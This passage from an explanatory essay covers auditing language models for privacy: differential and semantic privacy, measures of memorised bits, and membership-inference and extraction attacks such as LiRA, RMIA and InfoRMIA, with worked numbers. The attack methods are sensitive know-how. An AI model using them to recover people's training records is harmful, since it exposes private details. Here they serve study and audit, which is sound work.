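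b₀(x | t) = P(M(x) = t) b(x) / Σ P(M(z) = t) b(z)

with the sum over all possible datasets z. Now let x₋ᵢ be the dataset x with person i's record replaced by a fixed default value. If the observer knew that the procedure had run on the altered data, the same output would lead to

bᵢ(x | t) = P(M(x₋ᵢ) = t) b(x) / Σ P(M(z₋ᵢ) = t) b(z)

The observer has learned a general fact if both posteriors differ from the prior in the same way. Person i has lost privacy if they differ from each other. Kasiviswanathan and Smith call M ε-semantically private if, for every prior, output and person, and for every set S of datasets,

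|b₀(S | t) − bᵢ(S | t)| ≤ ε

Unlike the 2006 definition of the same name, this one works for any prior over the whole dataset.

They prove that differential privacy with δ = 0 limits the difference to e^ε − 1. At ε = 0.1, your record can change any observer's belief about anything by at most 10.5 percentage points. Conversely, for ε up to 0.45, limiting the difference to ε/2 guarantees differential privacy with a parameter of 3ε, so the two definitions are nearly equivalent.

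Once ε passes 0.69, the bound e^ε − 1 is greater than 1 and no longer limits anything, but the reasoning behind the theorem still gives a usable limit. Replacing one record changes the likelihood of each dataset by a factor of at most e^ε, so the odds of any statement differ between the two posteriors by a factor of at most e^(2ε). At ε = 1, an observer who would have put the chance of a diagnosis at 10% without your record could put it as high as 45% with your record.

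The guarantee is weaker when δ is above zero. It then holds only with high probability, and only if the data come from the observer's prior. The limit on the difference also becomes e^(3ε) − 1 plus a term that grows with δ, so it is informative only for ε below about 0.23. It is therefore uninformative for VaultGemma, which has an ε of 2.

Kifer and colleagues show why the prior has to be right. In their example, an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a woman called Jessie is Hispanic and is certain that the 99 other people in her dataset are not. In fact, all 100 are. A statistician publishes the number of Hispanic people with a little Gaussian noise, and the result is 101.3. The attacker has considered only two possible counts, 0 and 1. A result of 101.3 is extremely unlikely under either, but far more likely under 1 than under 0, so the attacker becomes certain that Jessie is Hispanic.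 If the attacker knew that a random substitute had replaced her record, the estimate would have stayed at 1%. A sensible attacker would realise that the prior was wrong. Kifer and colleagues call the jump to certainty a perceived breach, and note that differential privacy with δ = 0 protects people even from perceived breaches.

### The argument for using the prior

Some statisticians still prefer the older baseline. Gong and Meng (2020), in *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure*, object that the second posterior depends on a dataset that doesn't exist, in which an invented record replaces Alice's. It is unclear what a release computed from that dataset should tell anyone about the real Alice, because the answer depends on outside assumptions about how the two datasets are related. They would rather compare what an analyst believes before and after the actual release.

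Gong and Meng's approach suits their problem because the US Census Bureau must publish each state's exact population, however it protects the rest of the data. They assume the analyst already knows these totals and measure only what the remaining statistics add.

They also present a theorem that seems to make the comparison with an imaginary dataset unnecessary. They write that under differential privacy with δ = 0, the posterior probability of any value of a person's record is within a factor of e^ε of the prior, whatever the prior. But the proof works only if the person's record is independent of everyone else's. The clinic example breaks the limit, since the observer's belief about Alice roughly doubles when e^ε is only 1.1. The proof assumes that a different diagnosis for Alice would change one record, but this observer believes it would change at least 200.

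Kifer and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Census Bureau, defend comparing posteriors with each other for the 2020 census, the first to publish its results with a formal privacy guarantee. They argue that statisticians will never agree on the right prior, and that a guarantee based on today's prior may fail when observers learn something new. More importantly, comparing a posterior with the prior can show a large privacy loss even for people who aren't in the data.

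They also answer the complaint about invented records. Deleting Jessie's record is the simplest way to leave her out, but some versions of differential privacy require the dataset to keep its size, and replacing her record with a default one is arbitrary. They instead replace it with a random record, drawn from the probabilities that the attacker would assign to Jessie's record after seeing everyone else's data. The substitute then contains only what the others' records suggest about her. With this substitute and δ = 0, the probability of any value of Jessie's record differs by a factor of at most e^ε between the two posteriors, for every prior. If the attacker already knows all the other records, the second posterior equals the prior, so the dispute no longer arises.

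The nonexistent dataset is less of a conceptual problem than Gong and Meng suggest. Both posteriors use the same output t, and the imaginary data enter only through the probability that they would have produced t. Researchers running a drug trial reason in the same way when they estimate how patients would have fared without the drug. But the objection matters in practice for an auditor, because nobody outside the company can rerun the training without Alice's record, whereas one can at least ask an observer what they believed beforehand.

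### Relatives

Comparing what an observer learns with and without one person's record is a less convincing measure of privacy loss when other people's records contain the same information. In the earlier example of a household of ten who either all had flu or were all healthy, the clinic's noisy count could raise an observer's belief that Alice had flu from 50% to 99.3%. Without her record, the observer would still have reached 98.9%. By this measure, Alice's privacy loss is only 0.4 percentage points, even though the release leaves the observer almost certain that she had flu. The observer learned this from the records of the nine people she lives with, so it is hardly a general fact about people.

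Bassily, Groce and colleagues offer a way to deal with this in *Coupled-Worlds Privacy*. Their framework lets users choose separately which information to protect and which records to remove in the imaginary version. For instance, schools that pool their data could require that the results reveal no more about any student than if that student's entire school had stayed out. If the clinic removed Alice's whole household in the comparison, the observer would stay at 50%, and the loss would be 49.3 points.

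If the comparison removes everyone's records, the imaginary release contains no information and the observer's second posterior equals the prior. The two sides of the dispute are therefore at opposite ends of one scale, from removing one person's records to removing everyone's. Removing the records of a family, a village or everyone with a rare mutation falls in between, and no theorem establishes how large a group must be before a fact about it counts as general.

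Differential privacy gives groups some protection, but less as they grow. Dwork and Naor note that c people together can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^(cε). At ε = 0.1, this is 2.7 for ten people and about 22,000 for a hundred. Without this weakness, a study could not detect a pattern shared by thousands of patients. The weakness also means that thousands of smokers might have kept insurance premiums down by refusing together to take part, though no single smoker could have.

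A general statement can also rest on very few people. Suppose a hospital has seen only five patients with a certain combination of symptoms, and three of them, including Ben, had the same disease. A model trained on their records might put the risk for such patients at 60%. Without Ben's record, it would be two out of four, or 50%. The 60% figure sounds like medical knowledge, but ten percentage points of it depend on one man's record. The with-and-without comparison measures that effect, however general the conclusion sounds.

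### A diagnosis from a language model

Suppose a hospital releases a language model trained on its notes, and an employer uses it to guess whether each of two employees has tuberculosis. Both do, and both their records were in the training data. As in the earlier tuberculosis example, the first has weight loss and a cough, and the second has only high blood pressure and knee pain. For simplicity, assume the employer adopts whatever probability the model gives. The numbers are hypothetical.

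| | Weight loss and cough | High blood pressure and knee pain |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's belief before using the model | 2% | 0.1% |
| Answer from a model trained without this patient | 30% | 0.1% |
| Answer from the released model | 31% | 40% |
| Change from prior to posterior | 29 points | 39.9 points |
| Difference between the two posteriors | 1 point | 39.9 points |

Both employees have lost a great deal of privacy when the loss is measured from the prior, but comparing the posteriors distinguishes the two cases. Almost all of what the employer learned about the first employee comes from other patients, and the model would make much the same prediction about a man with a cough who had never been to the hospital. The guess about the second comes entirely from that employee's own record.

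The first employee may still lose their job because of the model's answer. Rules on how employers may use medical predictions could prevent that harm, but removing the employee's record from the training data would not.

The table also leaves out the randomness of training, which makes two models trained on identical data give slightly different answers. If these answers typically vary by two points, a difference of one point is no evidence that the first patient's record had any effect. Kasiviswanathan and Smith's definition accounts for this by using the probability of each output over all possible runs, whereas two trained models supply only one run each.

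### What equivocation counts as leakage

Shannon's measure depends on the observer's prior. Mutual information is the drop in the observer's uncertainty about X after the release, so it counts everything the observer learns about X from any source.

Suppose doctors think it equally likely that 90% or 10% of people with a new combination of symptoms have a certain disease. Ben has the symptoms, so an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether he has the disease. A model trained on thousands of other patients then shows which percentage is correct. The uncertainty about Ben drops to 0.469 bits, and the mutual information between his diagnosis and the model is 0.531 bits, even though his record was never in the training data.

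The same would be true of a million other people with these symptoms. An auditor who added up their scores would conclude that the model had leaked 531,000 bits about people it was never trained on. The model has revealed only 1 bit about all of them together, namely which of the two possibilities is true, but the sum counts this bit again for each person.

The remedy is to assume that the observer already knows the general facts. Let θ be the true distribution from which the records come, here the true rate of the disease. The leakage that remains is

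I(X; Y | θ) = H(X | θ) − H(X | Y, θ)

Someone who knows θ has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Ben both before and after seeing the model, so the leakage is zero. If the model had instead memorised Ben's record and revealed his diagnosis, the uncertainty would fall from 0.469 bits to nothing, and the leakage would be 0.469 bits. The raw mutual information would be 1 bit. In general, the two are related by

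I(X; Y) = I(X; Y | θ) + I(X; θ) − I(X; θ | Y)

The last two terms together are the general knowledge about X that the observer gained from the release. They equal the information θ provides about X before the release, minus the information it could still add once the observer has the model.

Conditioning on θ also makes the two comparisons agree. Bassily and colleagues describe a dataset in which every record lies close to an unknown value, either +1 or −1, and a release that gives only the sign of the average. An observer who doesn't know the value learns almost everything about each person, so the release fails any test based on the prior. It passes the with-and-without test, because one record rarely changes the sign. If the observer already knows the value, the release passes both. More generally, when records are independent given θ, an observer who knows θ learns nothing more about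 Ben from other people's data, so the posterior without his record equals the prior.

The two measures also disagree when the data includes relatives. Someone who knows exactly how common flu is may still be unsure whether anyone in Alice's household has had it. A release that reveals this leaks up to 1 bit about her given θ, but the with-and-without comparison finds hardly any loss. Cuff and Yu's version of mutual information, which assumes that the observer knows everyone else's record, gives zero leakage. For an audit, conditioning on θ seems the better choice, because it excludes medical knowledge but still counts what a model reveals about a person through their family.

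It still has the weakness of averages. A limit on mutual information can still permit a procedure that publishes one random person's record in full, which Kasiviswanathan and Smith's definition rules out for any ε and δ below 1. Also, nobody knows the true distribution of clinical notes or web text, so an auditor has to approximate it with a reference model, and any general knowledge that the reference model lacks will look like memorisation.

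## How many bits about a training text does a language model hold?

To use conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | θ), an auditor needs to know its likely size and how to estimate it from one model and one text.

### Why an accurate model may have to memorise

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that memorisation is unavoidable for some tasks, whatever the training method. They measured it by the same conditional mutual information, which they write as I(X; M | P), where X is the whole training set, M is the trained model and P is the distribution of the data.

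Suppose a training set has n records of d bits each. For some tasks, any training algorithm that comes close to the best possible accuracy must produce a model that holds at least a fixed fraction of those n × d bits, whatever the type of model.

A model may need to store a whole record to recognize rare cases. Suppose each patient's record lists 1,000 yes-or-no traits. Patients with a rare condition all have the same values for 100 of them, and the other 900 are as random as coin tosses. If the training data contain only one such patient, nothing in the data shows which 100 traits matter. A second patient with the condition will match the first on about 550 traits, and an unrelated patient will match on about 500. These counts typically vary by about 16, so a model that stores the whole record can usually tell the two patients apart. A model that stores only 100 randomly chosen traits would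 see about 55 matches for the second patient and 50 for the unrelated one. Those counts typically vary by 5, so the model would often be wrong.

An observer who knows P already knows the 100 shared values, so a model that stores the first patient's record reveals 900 bits about the patient to that observer, none medically useful. If the data contained twenty such patients, training could keep the 100 traits they share and discard the rest. The pressure to memorise is therefore greatest for people who are the only example of their kind in the data.

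Brown and colleagues obtained a stronger result for a task designed to resemble language modelling. A nearly optimal model for this task must encode almost everything about a subset of records that makes up a fixed fraction of the data. In some settings it must even memorise records that could have been left out with almost no loss of accuracy. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) also concludes that memorisation is necessary when there are many yes-or-no features and only one relevant example.

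These results help explain why privacy protection makes models less useful. Differential privacy limits I(X; M | P), so a differentially private training method can't reach the best accuracy on tasks that require this quantity to be large. However, the tasks are simplified, and the proofs assume that the groups in the data are independent, which is far from true of language.

The theorems also don't show that an attacker with realistic computing power could extract the information. But in experiments on synthetic data, Brown and colleagues did recover one-of-a-kind records from simple classifiers, for example by searching for the input that maximized the classifier's probability for the relevant class.

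### From a distribution to one text

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the same quantity to language models. It calls I(X; Y | θ) unintended memorisation and the rest of I(X; Y) generalisation. If the training texts are independent draws from a distribution, the amounts memorised about each text sum to at most the amount memorised about the whole dataset, which can't exceed the information in the weights.

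The definition does not work for a single text, however. Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, but an auditor studying a particular letter has only that letter and one set of weights. The auditor can treat the letter as a random draw from all the letters people might write, but one draw is not enough to determine the entropy of that distribution. Estimating H(X | Y, θ) would also require many models trained on different datasets.

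Morris and colleagues therefore replace uncertainty with description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. Unlike entropy, it has a value for an individual text. Unintended memorisation becomes

K(x | θ) − K(x | θ, Y)

This is the number of bits the released model saves someone who already has the general knowledge θ and wants to encode the text.

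No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every text, so the researchers approximate it by compression. Arithmetic coding turns any language model into a compressor that stores a text x in about −log₂ P(x) bits, where P(x) is the probability that the model gives the text. For example, a token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 takes none.

A reference model stands in for θ. Let P_aud(x) be the probability of the text under the audited model and P_ref(x) its probability under the reference model. Someone who has only the reference model needs −log₂ P_ref(x) bits. Someone who has both can use whichever gives the shorter code, and needs −log₂ max{P_aud(x), P_ref(x)} bits. The difference is

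max{0, log₂ [P_aud(x) / P_ref(x)]}

So the estimate is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, with negative values set to zero. If a letter takes 300 bits to encode with the reference model and 260 with the audited one, the estimate is that the audited model has memorised 40 bits about it. If the letter takes 310 bits with the audited model, the estimate is zero.

This ratio compares how well two models predict the letter. Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior using a different ratio, which compares how probable the released model would have been with and without the letter in the training data. So a value of 40 bits does not mean that the odds of membership have risen by a factor of 2⁴⁰.

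Two models trained on similar data will differ a little on any text. Because of the cut-off, these differences count as memorisation when they favour the audited model but are ignored when they favour the other model.

The choice of reference model matters even more. For their experiments on web text, Morris and colleagues used a reference model trained on a larger dataset that included the audited model's training texts. Such a model predicts text well in general, but it may also have memorised part of the text being measured, and the ratio doesn't count what both models have memorised.

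### Filling a model with random strings

To find out how much a model can hold, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models (the type of neural network behind most chatbots) on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. Random strings contain no grammar or facts, and the researchers knew their exact distribution, so if a model could compress a training string below 704 bits, it must have memorised the difference.

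They trained models on more and more strings until the total number of memorised bits levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the model's weights). Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from about 3.5 to 3.8. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters could hold about 5,100 of these strings in full, or an average of about 70 bits about each of 51,000 strings.

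A later version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, reports the same estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. It received an honourable mention at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

The researchers then trained models on FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. As the dataset grew, the models memorised more until they reached their capacity, after which unintended memorisation fell as they began to generalise. A model with limited capacity can compress its training data more by storing a rule of grammar, which shortens the encoding of millions of texts, than by storing a detail that helps with only one.

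The models memorised texts with rare words most. Most of the twenty most memorised texts contained passages in languages that are uncommon in FineWeb, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. One model could reproduce a full sequence of Japanese words when given the first token, although the sequence was only one of about 260,000 training examples.

### An average of 0.002 bits per token

Modern language models train on far more text than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is 28.8 billion bits, which gives

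28.8 billion / 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits per token

This figure is an average, and it would be the same whether the model spread its capacity thinly over everything it reads or used it all on a small fraction of the texts. It therefore doesn't show how much the model holds about any particular text, and the Japanese example shows that the distribution can be very uneven. A developer could still quote the figure as proof that the model holds practically nothing about anyone. But a seven-digit phone number carries log₂(10,000,000) = 23.25 bits, so 28.8 billion bits would also be enough for more than 1.2 billion phone numbers, not counting the space needed to link them to names.

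The average is a better guide to how well an attacker can do across the whole dataset. Morris and colleagues fitted a scaling law that predicts the success of a simple membership test from the model's capacity divided by the number of training texts. The test flags a text as a member if the model gives it a high enough probability. They measure success by the F1 score, which combines the share of members the test finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

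They fitted the law on small models and checked it on two larger ones, choosing dataset sizes for which it predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. Each text was 64 tokens long.

| Capacity per training text | Predicted score | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

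The researchers describe the predictions as generally within 1.5 points of the observed scores, but those in the middle row were too high by 9 and 4 points. The law still gets the overall pattern right for models much larger than those used to fit it. The model with 8 billion parameters has only about 0.12 bits of capacity for every 64 tokens of training text, so the law predicts that the test would do no better than guessing on a typical text. This prediction does not cover texts that are unusual or that occur many times in the data.

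A theorem by Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, has the same limitation but covers every possible membership test. Suppose a developer has n pairs of records and tosses a coin to choose which record in each pair to train on, producing n bits in total. If the model reveals only a vanishing fraction of these bits, any test that flags a certain share of the training records must also flag almost as large a share of the records left out. But if the model reveals 1,000 bits about a million pairs, that is only 0.1% of the total, yet it could be enough to establish with certainty whether each of 1,000 people's records was in the training data.

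### Why more bits can mean less danger

In one experiment by Morris and colleagues, a membership test scored 0.97 even though the researchers could not extract any training texts from the model. This is possible because recognising a text takes much less information than reproducing it. If a model has memorised 100 of a text's 300 bits, a test can clearly distinguish that text from unseen ones, but an attacker would still have to supply the other 200 bits to reconstruct it.

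The count of memorised bits is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Suppose a model was trained on a letter that contains Alice's seven-digit phone number. Without the model, the number has 23.25 bits of uncertainty. Prompting the model with the words that precede the number in the letter reduces this to 2 bits. The model then gives the correct number a probability of 2⁻², so someone who samples one answer has a one in four chance of getting Alice's number.

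Suppose the same model also reduces the code length of a paragraph from 200 bits to 120. It has memorised 80 bits of the paragraph and only 21.25 bits of the phone number. But the chance that it produces the paragraph in one attempt is 2⁻¹²⁰, less than one in a trillion trillion trillion, so nobody will extract it this way. An auditor who ranked the two by memorised bits would still put the paragraph first.

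An attacker needs to know how many bits of a text x are left to guess, and an auditor can calculate this from the audited model alone as −log₂ P_aud(x). The auditor still needs the reference model to tell whether a low figure is due to memorisation. "Thank you for your time and consideration" may have only 2 bits left after its first three words, but it would have about 2 bits left under any other language model, so the audited model has revealed nothing about the people who wrote it. A useful audit would report both the bits that remain and the bits memorised.

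The number of bits that remain also depends on the prompt. Alice's number might have 2 bits left for someone who has the rest of the letter and 20 for someone who knows only her name. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three language models whose complete training data are public. They gave the models either the first 50 tokens of a training document or an ordinary sentence that did not occur in the data. The average share of a document that the models reproduced nearly word for word was 4 to 57 times higher with the document's opening than with the ordinary sentence, depending on the model and the data. With no prompt, or only one common word, the models reproduced about as much training text as they did from the openings, or more, in three of four comparisons, but most of this was licences, computer code and templates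 that occur many times in the data.

An auditor also has to decide which part of the text to measure. Suppose Alice's whole letter takes 600 bits to encode under the reference model, and the audited model has memorised only her phone number. Measured over the whole letter, the audited model has memorised just 3.5%, even though the phone number is the part she would least like a stranger to have.

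In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2,000 invented job applications. In most examples, the task was to find an applicant's contact details in the file, which a model can learn to do without memorising anyone's details. In a small share, the question was instead about the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the file, so the model could answer only by memorising it.

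When these examples made up 1% of the data, or 20 applicants, a model memorised their numbers almost perfectly while its average performance on new data looked good. A model trained on the 20 examples alone memorised far less. Developers usually stop training when performance on new data no longer improves. With only random numbers to learn, that happened after one pass through the data. The ordinary applications contained patterns that helped the model on new data, so training continued for several more passes, each of which repeated the random numbers. Real phone numbers and email addresses in otherwise predictable text can be memorised in much the same way.

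### The reference decides what counts as memorised

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that most measures of memorisation compare the probability a model gives to a text with some reference. The measures differ mainly in which reference they use, and that choice can change the result completely. Suppose a model trained on a hospital's notes gives a probability of 1/2 to the correct diagnosis in one patient's note, and that the diagnosis is a single token.

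| Reference | Probability of the diagnosis | Memorised bits |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary equally likely | 1 in 50,000 | 14.6 |
| A general language model | 1 in 64 | 5 |
| A model trained on other patients' notes from the same hospital | 1 in 4 | 1 |

The first reference counts everything the model has learned as memorisation, including English. The second excludes English but still counts what the model has learned about medicine and how this hospital writes its notes. Only the third comes close to isolating the effect of this patient's note, and it is the reference an outsider is least likely to have.

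Exposure is an early measure that avoids the problem by using artificial secrets. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues inserted random values into training text and checked how the trained model ranked each one among the values it could have had. If R is the set of possible values, the exposure is

log₂ |R| − log₂ (rank of the true value)

A seven-digit number has an exposure of 23.25 bits if the model gives it the highest probability, and 1 bit if it ranks in the middle. If the model gives Alice's number a probability of 1/4, at most four numbers can have a probability that high, so hers ranks fourth or better and its exposure is at least 21.25 bits.

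Ranking works well for random secrets because only memorisation would put the true value near the top. With real data, the surname Smith will outrank most alternatives whether or not the model has seen a particular Smith's file. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also had to use a much shorter list for real personal details, with at most 63 alternatives of the same type taken from the data. The highest possible exposure was then 6 bits, which meant only that the true value had ranked above 63 others.

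Counterfactual memorisation handles real text better. Zhang and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023, building on earlier work by Feldman. If A is the training algorithm, S and S′ are random subsets of the training data, and L(f, x) measures how well a model f predicts a text x, then

mem(x) = E[L(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[L(A(S′), x) | x ∉ S′]

The first term is the average over models trained with x, and the second is the average over models trained without it. When L is the logarithm of the text's probability, the result is in bits. It has the same form as Morris and colleagues' estimate without the cut-off, except that the reference is as close as possible to the audited model in everything but its exposure to x. This is the counterfactual that Kifer and colleagues use to define a breach, applied to a single text.

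It has two drawbacks for an audit. First, it is expensive, because someone has to train many models with the developer's data and methods. Second, the formula doesn't include the released model. Both terms are averages over possible training runs, so the result describes what the training procedure usually does with a text, and a particular run may have memorised much more or much less of it.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues reduce the computation by splitting the data at random into two halves and training one model on each. For a text in the first half, the second model is the reference. Averaged over all possible splits and training runs, the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the text equals counterfactual memorisation, but a single pair of models gives a noisy estimate. The method requires access to the training data, so it is more useful to a developer than to an outsider.

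### Memorised text or common text?

An auditor who can't train any models needs a comparison that can be made with the released model itself. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) propose one in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*. The usual extraction test splits a training text into a prefix p and a suffix s, and counts the text as memorised if the model is likely enough to continue p with s. They object that a suffix may be likely simply because it is common. If a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", it may just have learned that John Doe is a popular placeholder name.

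When Morris and colleagues removed duplicates and trained on enough text, their models completed training texts correctly about as often as texts they had never seen. Most of the correct completions of training texts would therefore have happened even if those texts had not been in the training data.

Tiwari and colleagues count a text as memorised only if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

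P(s) is the average probability of the suffix after prefixes drawn at random from the training data, estimated from 5,000 such prefixes. The first condition requires that someone could extract the suffix in a reasonable number of attempts. With m = 0.01, the value used for suffixes of four tokens, extraction would take 100 attempts or fewer on average. The second condition requires that the suffix be much more likely after its own prefix than elsewhere.

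To check the ratio, they compared it with counterfactual memorisation for 50 pairs of prefixes and suffixes from Wikipedia articles. The suffixes were names, ranging from "Starlicide", which occurs once in the data, to "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times. For each pair, they removed that exact combination from the data and trained a new model with 124 million parameters. The logarithm of the ratio correlated with counterfactual memorisation (r = 0.71).

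A correlation of 0.71 means that one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The ratio is therefore accurate enough to sort a large collection of texts roughly by how strongly the model has memorised them, but not to establish that a particular person's text is safe. Tiwari and colleagues recommend it for ranking rather than as an exact substitute for the other measure.

In a second experiment, both measures rose as the researchers replaced more of the loosely similar texts in the training data with exact copies. This supports the idea that the ratio can distinguish repetition of one text from exposure to many related ones, at least for sequences planted in a small dataset.

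They then applied the new test to two families of language models, Llama and OPT. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the usual test would classify as memorised failed the new test. Failure rates were highest for four-token names, many of which belonged to countries, politicians and celebrities. Even among sequences known to occur only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

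These percentages depend on the threshold n. Tiwari and colleagues set it separately for each model by splitting stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration" in half and averaging their ratios. But these ratios can be high, because the second half of a stock phrase is also much more likely after the first half than after a random piece of text. A sequence fails the test if its ending depends less on its beginning than in the average stock phrase, so failing doesn't prove that the ending is common. The result is fairly stable, since the number of four-token names that passed changed little until the researchers lowered the threshold by more than half. Still, it is better evidence that the usual test overstates memorisation than of the size of the overstatement.

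The ratio can also be high for general knowledge. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% after "The capital of France is" and one in 100,000 after a random prefix. The ratio is 90,000, although any competent language model would give the same answer. The logarithm of P(s | p) / P(s) measures how much information the prefix provides about the suffix, according to the model. Unintended memorisation is how much more information the model provides about the text than a good reference model would. Both are often high for names and other arbitrary details, but facts that follow from the context can have a high ratio without being memorised. In the earlier tuberculosis example, "weight loss and a cough" would raise the probability of the diagnosis well above its average even if the model had never seen this patient's record.

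The ratio has the practical advantage of needing no second model, only a random sample of prefixes from the training data and the probabilities that the released model gives to texts. Outsiders can draw such a sample for models with public training data, but for most commercial models they would have to guess what the data looked like. Further training to turn a model into a chatbot also changes its probabilities in ways that the method doesn't yet account for. Tiwari and colleagues limit their claims to texts that the auditor already has. Their test can help explain why a model reproduces a known passage, but it doesn't bound what an attacker with better prompts could extract.

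## How sure can an auditor be that a record was in the training data?

Membership is the simplest secret to audit because it is a single bit, so an auditor can compute equivocation and posterior risk for the same test and compare them.

Suppose a test flags 5% of the records that were in the training data and 0.1% of those that were not. Being flagged then has a likelihood ratio of 5% / 0.1% = 50, and not being flagged has a ratio of 95% / 99.9%, or about 0.95.

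| Prior | Posterior after a flag | Posterior without a flag | Drop in equivocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.022 bits out of 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.0095 | 0.002 bits out of 0.081 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.000095 | 0.00002 bits out of 0.0015 |

With even priors, the test flags only 2.55% of records. The observer's uncertainty about those records drops from 1 bit to 0.14 bits, but stays at almost 1 bit for the rest. An auditor who reported an equivocation of 0.978 bits out of 1 would make the model sound safe, even though each flagged person had a 98% probability of being in the training data.

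A test whose yes-or-no answer was right about 59% of the time for every record would lower the equivocation just as much without identifying anyone.

A flagged record is much less likely to be a member when members are rare. Among 100,000 records of which 1,000 are members, the test flags 50 members and 99 non-members. For a flagged record, the observer's probability of membership rises from 1% to 34%, and the entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 0.92. As in the example of Alice's email, the observer has learned something important about one person but is less certain than before whether that person's record was in the training data.

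### The best possible test

Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, describe the standard experiment as a game. A model's owner trains it and tosses a fair coin. Depending on the result, the owner shows the attacker either a record from the training data or a new one from the same population, and the attacker has to say which it is. The evidence is the likelihood ratio

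Λ = P(θ | training with the record) / P(θ | training without the record)

where θ stands for the weights of the released model. By a theorem that Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933, no test with the same rate of false alarms catches more members than one that flags the records with the highest Λ. The prior affects only where to put the threshold. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, an attacker with even priors should flag a record when Λ is above 1, and an attacker who thinks membership is 1% likely should wait until it is above 99.

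Nobody can compute Λ directly for a model with billions of weights, so attackers replace the weights with a single number, usually based on the probability the model gives to the correct answer or to the text. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) cites a 2019 result by Sablayrolles and colleagues that this replacement loses no information about membership, because the optimal score depends on the model only through how well it predicts the record. Their proof assumes idealised training, so a real model's weights might still reveal more than the single number does.

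LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, estimates Λ by training many comparison models, each on a random half of the available data. About half of them have therefore seen any given record. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, LiRA converts it to log-odds, φ = ln[p / (1 − p)]. It then fits one bell curve to the values of φ from the models that saw the record, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and another to the values from the models that didn't, with μ₀ and σ₀. If φ is the released model's value, the estimate is

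ln Λ = (φ − μ₀)² / 2σ₀² − (φ − μ₁)² / 2σ₁² + ln(σ₀ / σ₁)

Suppose the log-odds average 2 with the record and 1 without it, and both standard deviations are 0.5. If the released model's value is 2.2, Λ is about 16. But if the true standard deviations are 0.7, Λ is only about 4. An attacker with few comparison models can easily misestimate the standard deviations by this much.

RMIA, which Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri published in 2024, needs fewer comparison models. It divides the probability the released model gives the record by the average probability the comparison models give it. It then computes the same ratio for other records from the population. The score is the share of those records whose ratio is smaller than the audited record's by at least a chosen factor. This helps correct for records that are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them.

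Both attacks can run online, using comparison models trained with and without the record, or offline, using only models trained without it. Offline attacks take less computation because the attacker doesn't have to train more models for each new record.

### What the newer attacks change

Several recent attacks estimate the same likelihood ratio more precisely. The table gives the share of members each one identifies, next to the best result from an earlier attack in the same comparison. The first five rows are for false alarm rates of 0.1% or 1%. In the last three rows, the threshold is so high that the attack flags no non-members in the test set.

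| New attack and data | False alarms | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRMIA, news articles | 0.1% | 1.6% | 12.0% |
| InfoRMIA, CIFAR-10 images | 0.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| InfoRMIA, shopping records | 0.1% | 0% | 0.3% |
| BaVarIA, average of 12 tests, online | 1% | 26.6% | 27.2% |
| BaVarIA, average of 12 tests, offline | 1% | 21.6% | 24.6% |
| Pairwise ratios, CIFAR-10 images, online | none | 2.8% | 3.4% |
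| Pairwise ratios, CIFAR-100 images, online | none | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Pairwise ratios, CINIC-10 images, online | none | 4.3% | 5.5% |

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, noticed that RMIA's score is a count. If it compares each record with 1,000 others, only 1,001 scores are possible. When more than 0.1% of non-members tie for the highest score, no threshold can catch any members while keeping false alarms at 0.1%. InfoRMIA instead measures by how many bits, on average, a record explains the released model better than the other records do. For a single released model, this ranks records by

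log₂ [P_aud(x) / P_avg(x)]

where P_avg(x) is the average probability under the comparison models. This is Morris and colleagues' estimate of memorised bits without the cut-off at zero.

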